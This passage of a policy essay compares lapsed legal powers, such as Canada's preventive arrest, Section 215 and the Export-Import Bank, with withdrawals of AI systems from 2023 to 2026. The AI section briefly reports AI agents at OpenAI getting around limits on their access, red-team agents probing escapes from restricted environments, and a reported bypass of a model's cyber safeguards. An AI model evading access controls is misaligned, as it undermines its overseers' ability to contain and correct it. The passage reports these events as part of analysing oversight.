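By early December, some feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades, as members disagreed about the war with Iran and the bill's price of more than $1 trillion, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). The top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed adding Section 702 to the bill. Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, thought a renewal before January was unrealistic.

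On 3 December, Thune took the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government past 11 December and might include the defense and farm bills. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) doesn't list Section 702 among the package's likely contents, but negotiators hadn't yet released the text. Congress hadn't renewed the section by 4 December, and both chambers planned to leave Washington two weeks later.

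## Other powers that were allowed to expire

Because the agencies could keep collecting under Section 702 after June 2026, the lapse didn't show whether they needed Section 702. Some other powers did stop when they expired, at least for new cases, and officials had usually called those important too. If a power stops and nothing bad seems to happen, the officials may have been wrong about its importance. But legislators may also have let it expire because they knew it mattered little. The harm may be too rare or too secret to see, or other powers may have served the same purpose.

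### Canada's preventive arrests and investigative hearings

Canada created two unusual powers in its Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001. Preventive arrest let the police hold someone for up to 72 hours if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an attack was coming and suspected that detaining that person was necessary to prevent it. A judge could then order the person to accept conditions for up to a year, and could imprison anyone who refused. In an investigative hearing, a judge could make someone answer questions about past or future terrorism, although prosecutors generally couldn't use the answers against that person.

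The powers to hold investigative hearings and make preventive arrests were both due to expire in early 2007. *Better Late Than Never* (Roach, 2007) describes how they lapsed. In October 2006, a House of Commons committee unanimously recommended keeping investigative hearings until the end of 2011, but only to prevent imminent attacks. Most of its members also wanted to keep preventive arrest. The minority government instead asked the House to extend both powers unchanged for three years and said any amendments would have to wait.

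The public safety minister argued that preventive arrest could save lives. A newspaper had reported that the police planned to use investigative hearings in their inquiry into the 1985 Air India bombing, and it named a Liberal member's father-in-law as someone they might question. Conservatives said a lapse would threaten the inquiry. When the prime minister brought up the father-in-law in the House, the debate turned into an argument about who should apologize. On 27 February 2007 the House rejected the extension by 159 votes to 124.

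The vote is poor evidence that Parliament thought the country could do without the powers. The committee had members from parties on both sides of the vote, and all of them had been willing to keep a narrower form of investigative hearing. The government seems to have overestimated what the other parties would accept to avoid a lapse, and it lost a power that both sides might have kept on different terms.

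The members also had little evidence to rely on. The Senate committee's full review came out five days before the vote, and the Commons committee's came out afterwards. Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, finds that neither committee's work influenced the debate. He recommends that an independent expert should report first, as in Britain and Australia.

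According to *Legislative Summary of Bill S-7* (Bird and Valiquet, 2012), there had been no investigative hearings by February 2007 and no reported preventive arrests. Prosecutors had tried to hold one hearing during the Air India trial. The witness challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld the power in 2004, but the hearing never took place. The Senate committee admitted that it was hard to judge whether the country needed powers that nobody had used, but still recommended extending them for three years.

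After the lapse, the police still had peace bonds, court orders that Parliament had extended to terrorism suspects in 2001 with no expiry date. A judge can use a peace bond to impose conditions on someone for a year if there is reasonable fear that the person will commit a terrorism offense. The police need a warrant to arrest the person and can't use the bond to hold anyone for 72 hours, so it is a poor substitute if an attack may be hours away. In less urgent cases it can serve much the same purpose. Roach mentions two youths in Toronto who became subject to peace bonds in 2007 after prosecutors stayed the terrorism charges against them. The police had no similar substitute for the power to compel answers, though they kept their ordinary ways of investigating.

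Governments repeatedly introduced bills to restore both powers, but the bills died when Parliament dissolved, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening Counter Terrorism Legislation* (2013). Parliament restored the powers in July 2013, more than six years after they had lapsed. It added safeguards, including a requirement that ministers give reasons each year for or against a further extension.

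Preventive arrest then lapsed twice more. It expired on 25 October 2018, and Parliament re-enacted it the following June with a stricter test. Since 2015, the police had needed to suspect only that an arrest was "likely" to prevent terrorism, and Parliament restored the older requirement that it be "necessary".

The third lapse, on 21 June 2024, happened almost by neglect. The 2019 law required a parliamentary committee to finish reviewing the power at least a year before it expired, so that the government would have time to seek an extension. No committee started a review, and nobody proposed an extension. In the RCMP's *Annual Report of the Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* for the year to July 2023, the minister wrote that he looked forward to Parliament's review, but the report also notes that nobody had sought one.

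The police never used preventive arrest while it was in force, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Annual Report by the Attorney General of Canada Concerning Recognizance with Conditions*. The attorney general still considered it an important tool, but he named no case from the earlier lapses in which the police had needed it.

### How long would a lapse have to last?

Even if preventive arrest were valuable, these lapses might not have shown it. If the power would stop one attack every 20 years on average, and those attacks came at random, there was almost a three-in-four chance that none would come during the first lapse, which lasted about six years and four months. Canada would have to go without the power for about 60 years before that chance fell to 5 percent.

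The years when the power was in force are more informative. There were about 15 of them, and the police made no preventive arrests in that time. If they had needed one every three years on average, the chance of making none would be less than 1 percent. If they had needed one every 20 years, the chance would be nearly half. The record is therefore strong evidence that the police don't regularly need the power, but it is hardly any evidence against the possibility that they might need it in a rare emergency.

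The public safety minister made only the second claim, saying that the police might require the power in "exigent circumstances". This is a sensible reason to keep a power that imposes little burden and is supervised by judges, but it also means he would want to keep the power however long it went unused. Roach criticizes the Commons committee for not asking why officials hadn't used the powers or why they still wanted them. The answers might have been more useful than waiting several more years. The police could have described a specific situation, such as a suspect about to leave home with a weapon, and explained why they couldn't arrest him for an ordinary crime.

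### Section 215 and investigations that had already begun

Congress has let Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the power to obtain business records, lapse twice. The first lapse, in June 2015, lasted one day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later pointed out that the intelligence agencies hadn't reported any disruption. This means little, since few investigations would fail because a request for records arrived a day late.

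The second lapse began on 15 March 2020 and has lasted more than six years. The Senate had passed a bill to revive Section 215 and the two provisions that expired with it, which covered roving wiretaps and "lone wolf" suspects. But House Democrats passed a $2 trillion coronavirus relief law and left Washington without taking up that bill (Savage, 2020, *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*).

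An exception in the law preserves the old power for any "particular foreign intelligence investigation" that began before the deadline, and for any offense that began or occurred before it. In investigations covered by the exception, the FBI can ask the surveillance court for almost any relevant record. In other investigations, it can ask only for records from airlines and other transport companies, hotels and similar businesses, storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies. It must also give specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent.

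Suppose the FBI opened an investigation of a foreign spy network in 2018 and finds a new suspect in 2026. If the suspect belongs to that network, agents can use Section 215 to request his internet records under the 2018 investigation, but not under a new one. They therefore have a reason to attach new leads to old cases, and an investigation of a large spy network or terrorist group might stay open for decades.

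The exception in Section 215 has no end date, though a House bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add one. The transition clause for Section 702 is stricter, because the court approvals it preserves run out within about a year.

In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that the lapse had created "critical gaps in our investigative options." The FBI had used the exception in a limited number of cases and had not used the expired powers in any investigation begun after the deadline. It also had not collected the same information under the president's own claimed powers.

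The department conceded that the FBI might get some records with a grand jury subpoena, a national security letter or an ordinary court order. But some investigations of foreigners don't involve a crime, so criminal powers aren't available. In others, the FBI may not have enough unclassified information to put before an ordinary court. These arguments are more useful than a general warning about terrorism because they identify the kind of case in which the substitutes would fail. The letter doesn't give an example or say how often such cases arise.

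ODNI reports that the court issued six orders for business records in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. ODNI identified none for investigations that fall outside the exception. This may be because investigators of newer cases don't need hotel or car rental records, obtain them in other ways, or can't meet the stricter standard. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include records that agents wanted but had no legal way to request.

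A small number of orders can also involve a lot of information. The three orders in 2025 produced about 268,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, while the six in 2023 produced about 5,400. Three orders could also matter a great deal if each was essential to a major espionage case.

National security letters may have filled part of the gap. The FBI can use them to get phone, financial and credit records that are relevant to a national security investigation. In 2015, PBS's *With or Without the Patriot Act* reported that more than 300,000 letters had been issued in the previous ten years, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation. If an agent can get the same phone records with a letter, Section 215 isn't indispensable, even though the records may be. The lapse may also do less for privacy than its supporters hoped, because some requests would move from a power that a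 court supervises to one that it doesn't.

The substitutes didn't cover everything in 2015. ZwillGen's *3 Lapsed USA PATRIOT Act Amendments* cites unnamed officials who said the exception wouldn't be enough to continue the bulk collection of phone records. That program was gone by the time of the longer lapse in 2020. In August 2019, seven months before that lapse, the NSA had also suspended the narrower program that replaced it and deleted the records it had gathered, so the law's best-known use had already stopped when Congress let the authority expire.

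### Damage at the Export-Import Bank

The Export-Import Bank helps foreign customers buy American goods. It lends money, guarantees private loans, and insures exporters against customers who don't pay. Congress let the bank's charter expire in mid-2015. The bank can't approve new transactions during a lapse, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* explains.

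Supporters of the bank say it finances exports that private lenders won't. Critics argue that much of the money goes to companies that could have borrowed elsewhere, in which case a lapse should do little harm. Economists could test these claims much more easily than claims about terrorism, because customs records show the type, destination and value of a country's exports.

*EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares American exports of products the bank had supported with exports of products it hadn't. It also compares both groups with other rich countries' exports of the same products to the same destinations. Suppose American sales of turbines to Brazil fell after 2015, while German sales held up. Weak demand in Brazil couldn't explain the difference. If exports of American products the bank had never supported also held up, a general decline in American exports couldn't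 explain it either.

They found that exports fell by about $4.50 for every $1 of support that the bank withdrew. The figure is plausible because an exporter typically needs only 20 to 25 cents of working capital for each dollar of sales, so $1 of financing can support $4 or $5 of exports. Relative to other exporters listed on the stock market, those that had relied on the bank lost 12 percent of their revenue, 14 percent of their capital and 10 percent of their jobs. They didn't make up for the lost exports by selling more at home.

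Private banks evidently didn't fill the gap. Matray and colleagues suggest that they found it hard to judge foreign buyers or enforce contracts abroad, and that some had enough market power to profit by restricting credit. The losses were largest for companies that already had trouble borrowing and for sales to risky countries or those with weak legal systems. But the critics were partly right, since companies with a low return on additional capital hardly changed their investment, which suggests that they hadn't needed the bank's help.

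These estimates cover more than the lapse. The bank was closed from July to December 2015, when Congress restored its charter. Until 2019, it then had too few board members to approve large loans, which left it "functionally crippled", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Export-Import Bank*. Its support for exports fell by 84 percent from 2015 to 2019. Quarterly data show that companies began to suffer just after the charter expired, but a six-month lapse followed by a full recovery would surely have done less damage.

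The result also isn't settled. Matray and colleagues note that two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the bank increases exports. Their comparisons rule out more alternative explanations, including trouble in any one industry and the trade war with China that began in 2018. Their result would still be wrong if something else hurt only the supported American products from mid-2015.

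Congress renewed the charter in December 2019 for seven years, and it expires again on 31 December 2026 unless Congress acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). The Chamber, which represents many businesses that export, wants a ten-year renewal.

The lapse was therefore harmful, but the bank wasn't indispensable to Congress, which accepted a closed or badly weakened bank for nearly four years. The harm fell on particular exporters and their workers, and most voters had no reason to notice it.

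### Which powers legislators let go

Suppose that ten powers come up for renewal. Losing any one of eight of them would do 10 points of harm, and losing either of the other two would do 1 point. A sensible legislature lets only those two lapse. The average harm for all ten powers is 8.2 points, but someone who studies the two lapses finds an average of 1 point and concludes that officials exaggerate the harm of losing a power. Lapsed powers become a more misleading guide to the renewed ones as legislators get better at choosing which to renew.

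This selection bias is strongest for Canada's lapse in 2024, when neither ministers nor members of Parliament thought preventive arrest was worth a review. It is also strong for the American phone records program, which the NSA had already abandoned. These lapses probably did little harm, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a government lost a power it used every day.

The bias is weaker if a power expires for reasons unrelated to its value. Canada's 2007 vote had more to do with a minority government and a bitter party quarrel than with the merits of the powers. Matray and colleagues attribute the Export-Import Bank's troubles mainly to conservative Republicans' strategy of blocking President Obama's policies and nominees. If they are right, the bank is a better guide to what losing a useful program might do. The damage was also clearest in the bank's case.

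Legislators also choose how long a lapse lasts. Congress ended the 2011 aviation lapse after two weeks, once construction companies and workers complained, but it has left Section 215 expired since 2020. The loss of Section 215 may have done more harm than the long lapse suggests, because legislators respond to harm they can see, and an investigation that fails for lack of a record may stay secret for years. Legislators can also tolerate visible harm if it falls on people with little influence over them.

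The lapses give us a reason to discount official statements that a power is important. Canadian ministers said this about a power the police had never used, and they would presumably have said the same if the police had used it every week. The Justice Department's explanation of why subpoenas sometimes fail deserves more weight, because someone could check whether such cases exist.

An agency that loses a power could collect this evidence itself. Whenever its staff would have used the power, they could record what they wanted, what they used instead, how long the delay was, and whether they dropped the lead. Much of the record would have to stay secret, but an inspector general could check it and report the totals to the legislature. An agency that wants the power back has a motive to exaggerate its losses, so the inspector should examine individual cases to see whether another method would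 have worked.

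## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Nobody seems to have kept a record of that kind when companies and governments withdrew AI systems between 2023 and 2026. Most of what we know about the effects comes from officials, contractors and the companies involved. Most of the systems were products or tools rather than AI mandates, so these cases probably understate the harm that letting a mandate lapse would do.

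The harm also depends on what alternatives the user has. A user who loses one model can often switch to another from the same company. Losing a provider is harder, because the user needs a different company's model and may have to get it approved and connected to other software. Losing AI altogether would mean doing the work by hand or leaving it undone, but that did not happen in any of these cases.

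| What users lost | Notice | Substitutes | Evidence of effects | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | About a day | Coding assistants, or ways around the ban | Programmers' activity on GitHub | After about four weeks |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Users' complaints | Within days, for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks | Newer OpenAI models | Users' complaints | No |
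| Claude at US civilian agencies, from February 2026 | Up to six months | OpenAI and Google models | Officials' statements | From March, after a court order |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | Six months | OpenAI, Google and xAI models | Statements by officials and a contractor | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Older Claude models and rivals' models | Company and news accounts | After 19 days |
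| OpenAI's most capable models, for its own research, September 2026 | Internal decision | Less capable models | OpenAI's account | After 11 days |

### Losing one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner and complained. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and kept to that decision despite more protests.

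Comparing the two models on mathematics or coding would have missed what these users wanted. A delegator checking whether a substitute is good enough could make the same mistake, because people may depend on something nobody has thought to measure.

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after a report that users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

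The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and users had the model back the next day. Nobody could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, so the suspension is weak evidence about dependence. But it shows how a restriction can affect people it wasn't aimed at. The government had acted only against foreign nationals, yet Americans also lost the model because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A delegator that wanted to end only part of an AI mandate could have the same problem if the system wasn't built to let the rest continue.

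Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Subscribers soon had to pay extra for the model, though this had little to do with the suspension. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said at launch that subscriptions would include the model for only two weeks.

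The suspension may have had a larger effect on people who were deciding what to use next. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions reports that the suspension renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology. If those efforts succeed, a later withdrawal would do less harm there.

### OpenAI stops its own models

OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in 2026 after AI agents in its research systems got around limits on their access. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The second pause, in September, also stopped staff from using these models for some kinds of work. Training and internal use resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The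 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses set OpenAI back, but nobody outside the company can tell how far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the stricter security standards over the summer caused "significant costs and delays" to research. Better monitoring also added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI assessed individual tasks before letting them resume and gave priority to moving its safety research into the more secure systems.

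The September pause did better than most of the stopgaps Congress has passed, because OpenAI used the time to improve its security. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But OpenAI decided for itself when the fixes were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said they hadn't verified this.

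OpenAI could stop this work because it owned the models and much of the harm from the delay fell on the company. A hospital or benefits office that had handed decisions to one of those models would have had less choice about when to stop, and the delay would have harmed its patients or claimants.

### Claude at civilian agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it," according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (2026), but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out.

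Several civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's products within days. A Treasury spokesman said that about 100 engineers had been using them to write code and that moving to other products had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The engineers switched to OpenAI's and Google's tools and began testing one from Elon Musk's company xAI. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to work with several companies' models, so it could replace Claude and keep the chatbot. It switched to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*. NASA had one Claude chatbot in a pilot and another planned, and it wasn't clear that either had a replacement ready.

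These agencies had had little time to become dependent on Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services had given it to all its staff only in December, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Agency officials also had a reason to say the change was going well, because they worked for the president who had ordered it. Still, the Treasury's account is believable for coding, since a programmer can usually try a rival's assistant in an afternoon. The account doesn't show whether the engineers' code got better or worse.

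Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, and the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for other agencies, put Anthropic back on its list of suppliers. In August the judge ruled permanently against part of the government's action.

Civilian use then grew well beyond its earlier level. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product rose about eightfold between February and October, though Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a new government-wide deal with a 40 percent discount on usage-based charges. It replaced an introductory offer that had cost agencies $1.

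In the worked example of the city, the supplier raised its terms once the city depended on it. Agencies now pay more for Claude too, but they are in a stronger position than the city was because the Treasury has shown that it can move its engineers to a competitor. The new deal also doesn't commit them to a minimum spend.

### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon took much longer to replace Claude. When Trump gave the order, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to an Axios report that ExecutiveGov cites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the war (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed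 to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

The six months ran out in late August, but people familiar with the Pentagon's work told the BBC that it was still using Claude at the end of September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a copy of the BBC's report, describes the military's use of Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data platform. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to help identify possible targets, and officials used the technology to prepare short briefs for their superiors, so Claude had no formal authority of its own.

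Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said the delay indicated that such tools are "not just plug and play". Claude probably was hard to remove from Maven, but the delay may also have had other causes. The Pentagon was fighting a war and had good reason to keep a working tool for as long as it could. The law was also unsettled until 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Ten days later, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

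Missing the August deadline also had no automatic consequence. The Pentagon had set the deadline for itself, and Claude kept working after it passed. If a sunset clause had ended the legal authority to use Claude that day, the Pentagon would have had to finish sooner, ask for an extension or break the law.

The effects of the change remain unclear. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't hampered operations. Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so he was unlikely to say otherwise in public. Nine days after the Pentagon's announcement, the Congressional Research Service still listed the difficulty and cost of switching between AI models as a question for Congress.

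The appeals court's reasoning also shows how dependence can become a reason to end a delegation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The more the military relied on Claude, the more harm a refusal would do. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

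The Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded provider in a little over seven months, during a war, but only because other companies sold similar models. If it had lost all such models, it would have had to find more analysts or process less intelligence.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is the oldest withdrawal and the one researchers have studied most closely. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March over privacy concerns, and it started the next day. It ended in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority. Many programmers used ChatGPT to write and fix code, and they leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Researchers could therefore compare the work of programmers in Italy during the ban with that of programmers in countries that kept ChatGPT.

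In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Part of the recovery may have come from people getting around the ban, since more people used tools to bypass censorship. The estimated fall seems too large for the loss of a tool that had existed for only four months.

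Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a more mixed result. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more and better code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that this fits some experiments in which AI didn't help junior programmers or even slowed them down.

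*Beyond Code* (2025) reached a different conclusion from the same ban. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks after the ban ended. Italians already averaged more commits (saved sets of changes to code), at 5.33 a week against 4.73 in the other two countries, so the study compared changes in each group's activity. It estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent, and that inexperienced programmers gained mainly in productivity.

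The two studies therefore disagree about who was better off with ChatGPT. They measured output differently and used different comparison groups. Both also had to treat everyone in Italy as having lost ChatGPT, although some had never used it and others got around the ban. *Beyond Code* covers only public projects, so it doesn't show what happened inside companies.

Neither study measured what happens when programmers lose AI altogether, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. ChatGPT was also so new that nearly all of the programmers who lost it had learned to code without it.

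## Whether AI mandates would become impossible to end sooner than statutory programs

Programmers in Italy could fall back on skills they had learned before ChatGPT. In ten years' time, a city may have caseworkers who have never decided an application without AI, or no caseworkers at all. AI mandates might therefore become impossible to end much sooner than statutory programs do. The argument for this has four premises:

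1. Reliance on AI grows quickly.
2. People lose the ability to do the work without it.
3. Those who stop using AI lose out to rivals who keep it.
4. The lapse cost therefore soon exceeds the most that the delegator will bear.

All four have to be true of the same mandate. The argument is also about speed, because some statutory programs become impossible to end too, just more slowly.

### How fast reliance grows

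AI can take over one kind of work very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers there now mostly direct and review the work. Each typically adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

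Anthropic makes the tool, so it is not a typical user. Fortune (2026) reports lower figures elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was writing about 30 percent of the company's code, and a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub.

Most American firms are moving much more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of them used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, and gives an expected share of 22 percent within six months. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December to early May. Large firms use AI more, so the working paper's figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number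 of employees.

Growth was faster in the year to September 2025, when the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). At that rate, the share would double in about 16 months. The long-run trend is hard to read because in November the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026). Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against treating the jump between the two versions as new adoption.

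Firms may also rely on AI more than their managers realize. In another survey Allen cites, about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but some of the gap could come from employees whose AI use their employers don't count.

None of these figures measures AI mandates. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as a firm using AI, just like an insurer that lets AI settle claims. Slow national adoption is therefore only weak evidence against the premise. The harm to a city from letting a mandate lapse depends on how much of a particular job it has handed to AI, and that share can grow quickly. At Anthropic, AI went from writing very little of the code to writing most of it in about 15 months.

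### Whether people lose the ability to do the work

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyn and colleagues compared how often experienced doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of patients to 22.4 percent, so the doctors missed adenomas in perhaps six more patients out of every hundred.

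Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the research on AI and doctors' reasoning and treats this kind of result as a reason for further study rather than proof. Comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them, such as in the mix of patients. There is still a plausible mechanism, since in another experiment doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths for them.

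A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimeters across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

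| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better, and two stayed about the same. But the trial could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period. They had also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which might have hidden some loss of skill.

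Both studies could be right, because Budzyn and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would make a lapse less risky for a delegator, since a doctor who was out of practice at first might soon recover.

But these doctors carried on doing colonoscopies throughout. Under an AI mandate, people may stop doing the work and then leave. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, in which AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. If a screening program then cut its staff by 44 percent, it would have to increase its remaining staff by almost 80 percent to go back to the old method, even if every remaining radiologist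 was as skilled as before.

A shortage of trained staff could start before AI takes over a job. If students expect AI to decide benefit claims in five years, few of them will train as caseworkers now, and the city will have less reason to pay for their training. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The expectation may then make the city need AI sooner. This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

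The evidence that individuals lose their skills is mixed and comes from one medical procedure. An organization that stops hiring people to do a job will surely lose the ability to do it, but the organization decides how quickly that happens.

### What rivals do

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make AI very hard to give up. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on people for defense or economic planning may fall behind its rivals. They add that the more a company or country loses by limiting its use of AI, the stronger its incentive to get around the limit, so they expect such limits to delay the problem rather than solve it.

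Competition makes an AI mandate harder to end when the lapse covers only some of the competitors. Suppose two insurers let AI settle their claims, and going back to human staff would raise an insurer's prices by 5 percent. If only one of them stops using AI, it may lose many of its customers to the other. If a regulator ends both mandates on the same day, customers pay more, but neither insurer gains an advantage. A national regulator can do this for companies that compete only at home, but not for exporters or armies, because it has no authority over their foreign rivals.

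The city that decides rent assistance has no such rival. If it stops using AI, the lapse may be expensive and slow, but its tenants can't take their applications to another city's office. Many government mandates are like this, so the premise about rivals fails for them, and the argument has to rely on the other three premises.

Some evidence counts against the premise even for companies. About four in five American firms reported no AI use in early 2026, and rivals with AI had evidently not driven them out of business. This may change as AI improves, and the firms that don't use it may be in trades where it helps least. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is also weak evidence, since it shows only that a company in a fiercely competitive industry can briefly stop using its best models for some work.

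### How soon the cost becomes too high

A simple formula shows why the speed of growth matters so much. Let L₀ be the lapse cost when the mandate starts, and suppose that it doubles every d months. Let T be the most that the delegator will bear. The lapse cost reaches T after

d × log₂(T/L₀) months.

The logarithm is the number of times the lapse cost must double to grow from L₀ to T. If the delegator will bear up to eight times the original lapse cost, the logarithm is three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Once the lapse cost passes T, the delegator will renew whatever the review finds, although the parties may still bargain over the terms.

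| Lapse cost doubles every | Renewal becomes a formality after |
|---|---|
| 48 months | 12 years |
| 16 months | 4 years |
| 8 months | 2 years |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the harm from letting an AI mandate lapse grows. The available substitutes are crude because they measure use, and a power's use can double without doubling the harm from losing it. The number of foreigners targeted under Section 702 doubled about every six years between 2013 and 2025. If the harm from losing that authority grew at the same rate, three doublings would take about 18 years. The 16-month row uses the growth in American firms' AI use in the year to September 2025.

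Suppose the city renews its mandate every two years. If the harm a lapse would cause doubles every 48 months, the city has five chances to refuse renewal, in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, before the harm reaches its limit. If the harm doubles every 8 months, it reaches the limit just as the first renewal is due, so a term that works well for a slow-growing program can be far too long for a fast-growing one.

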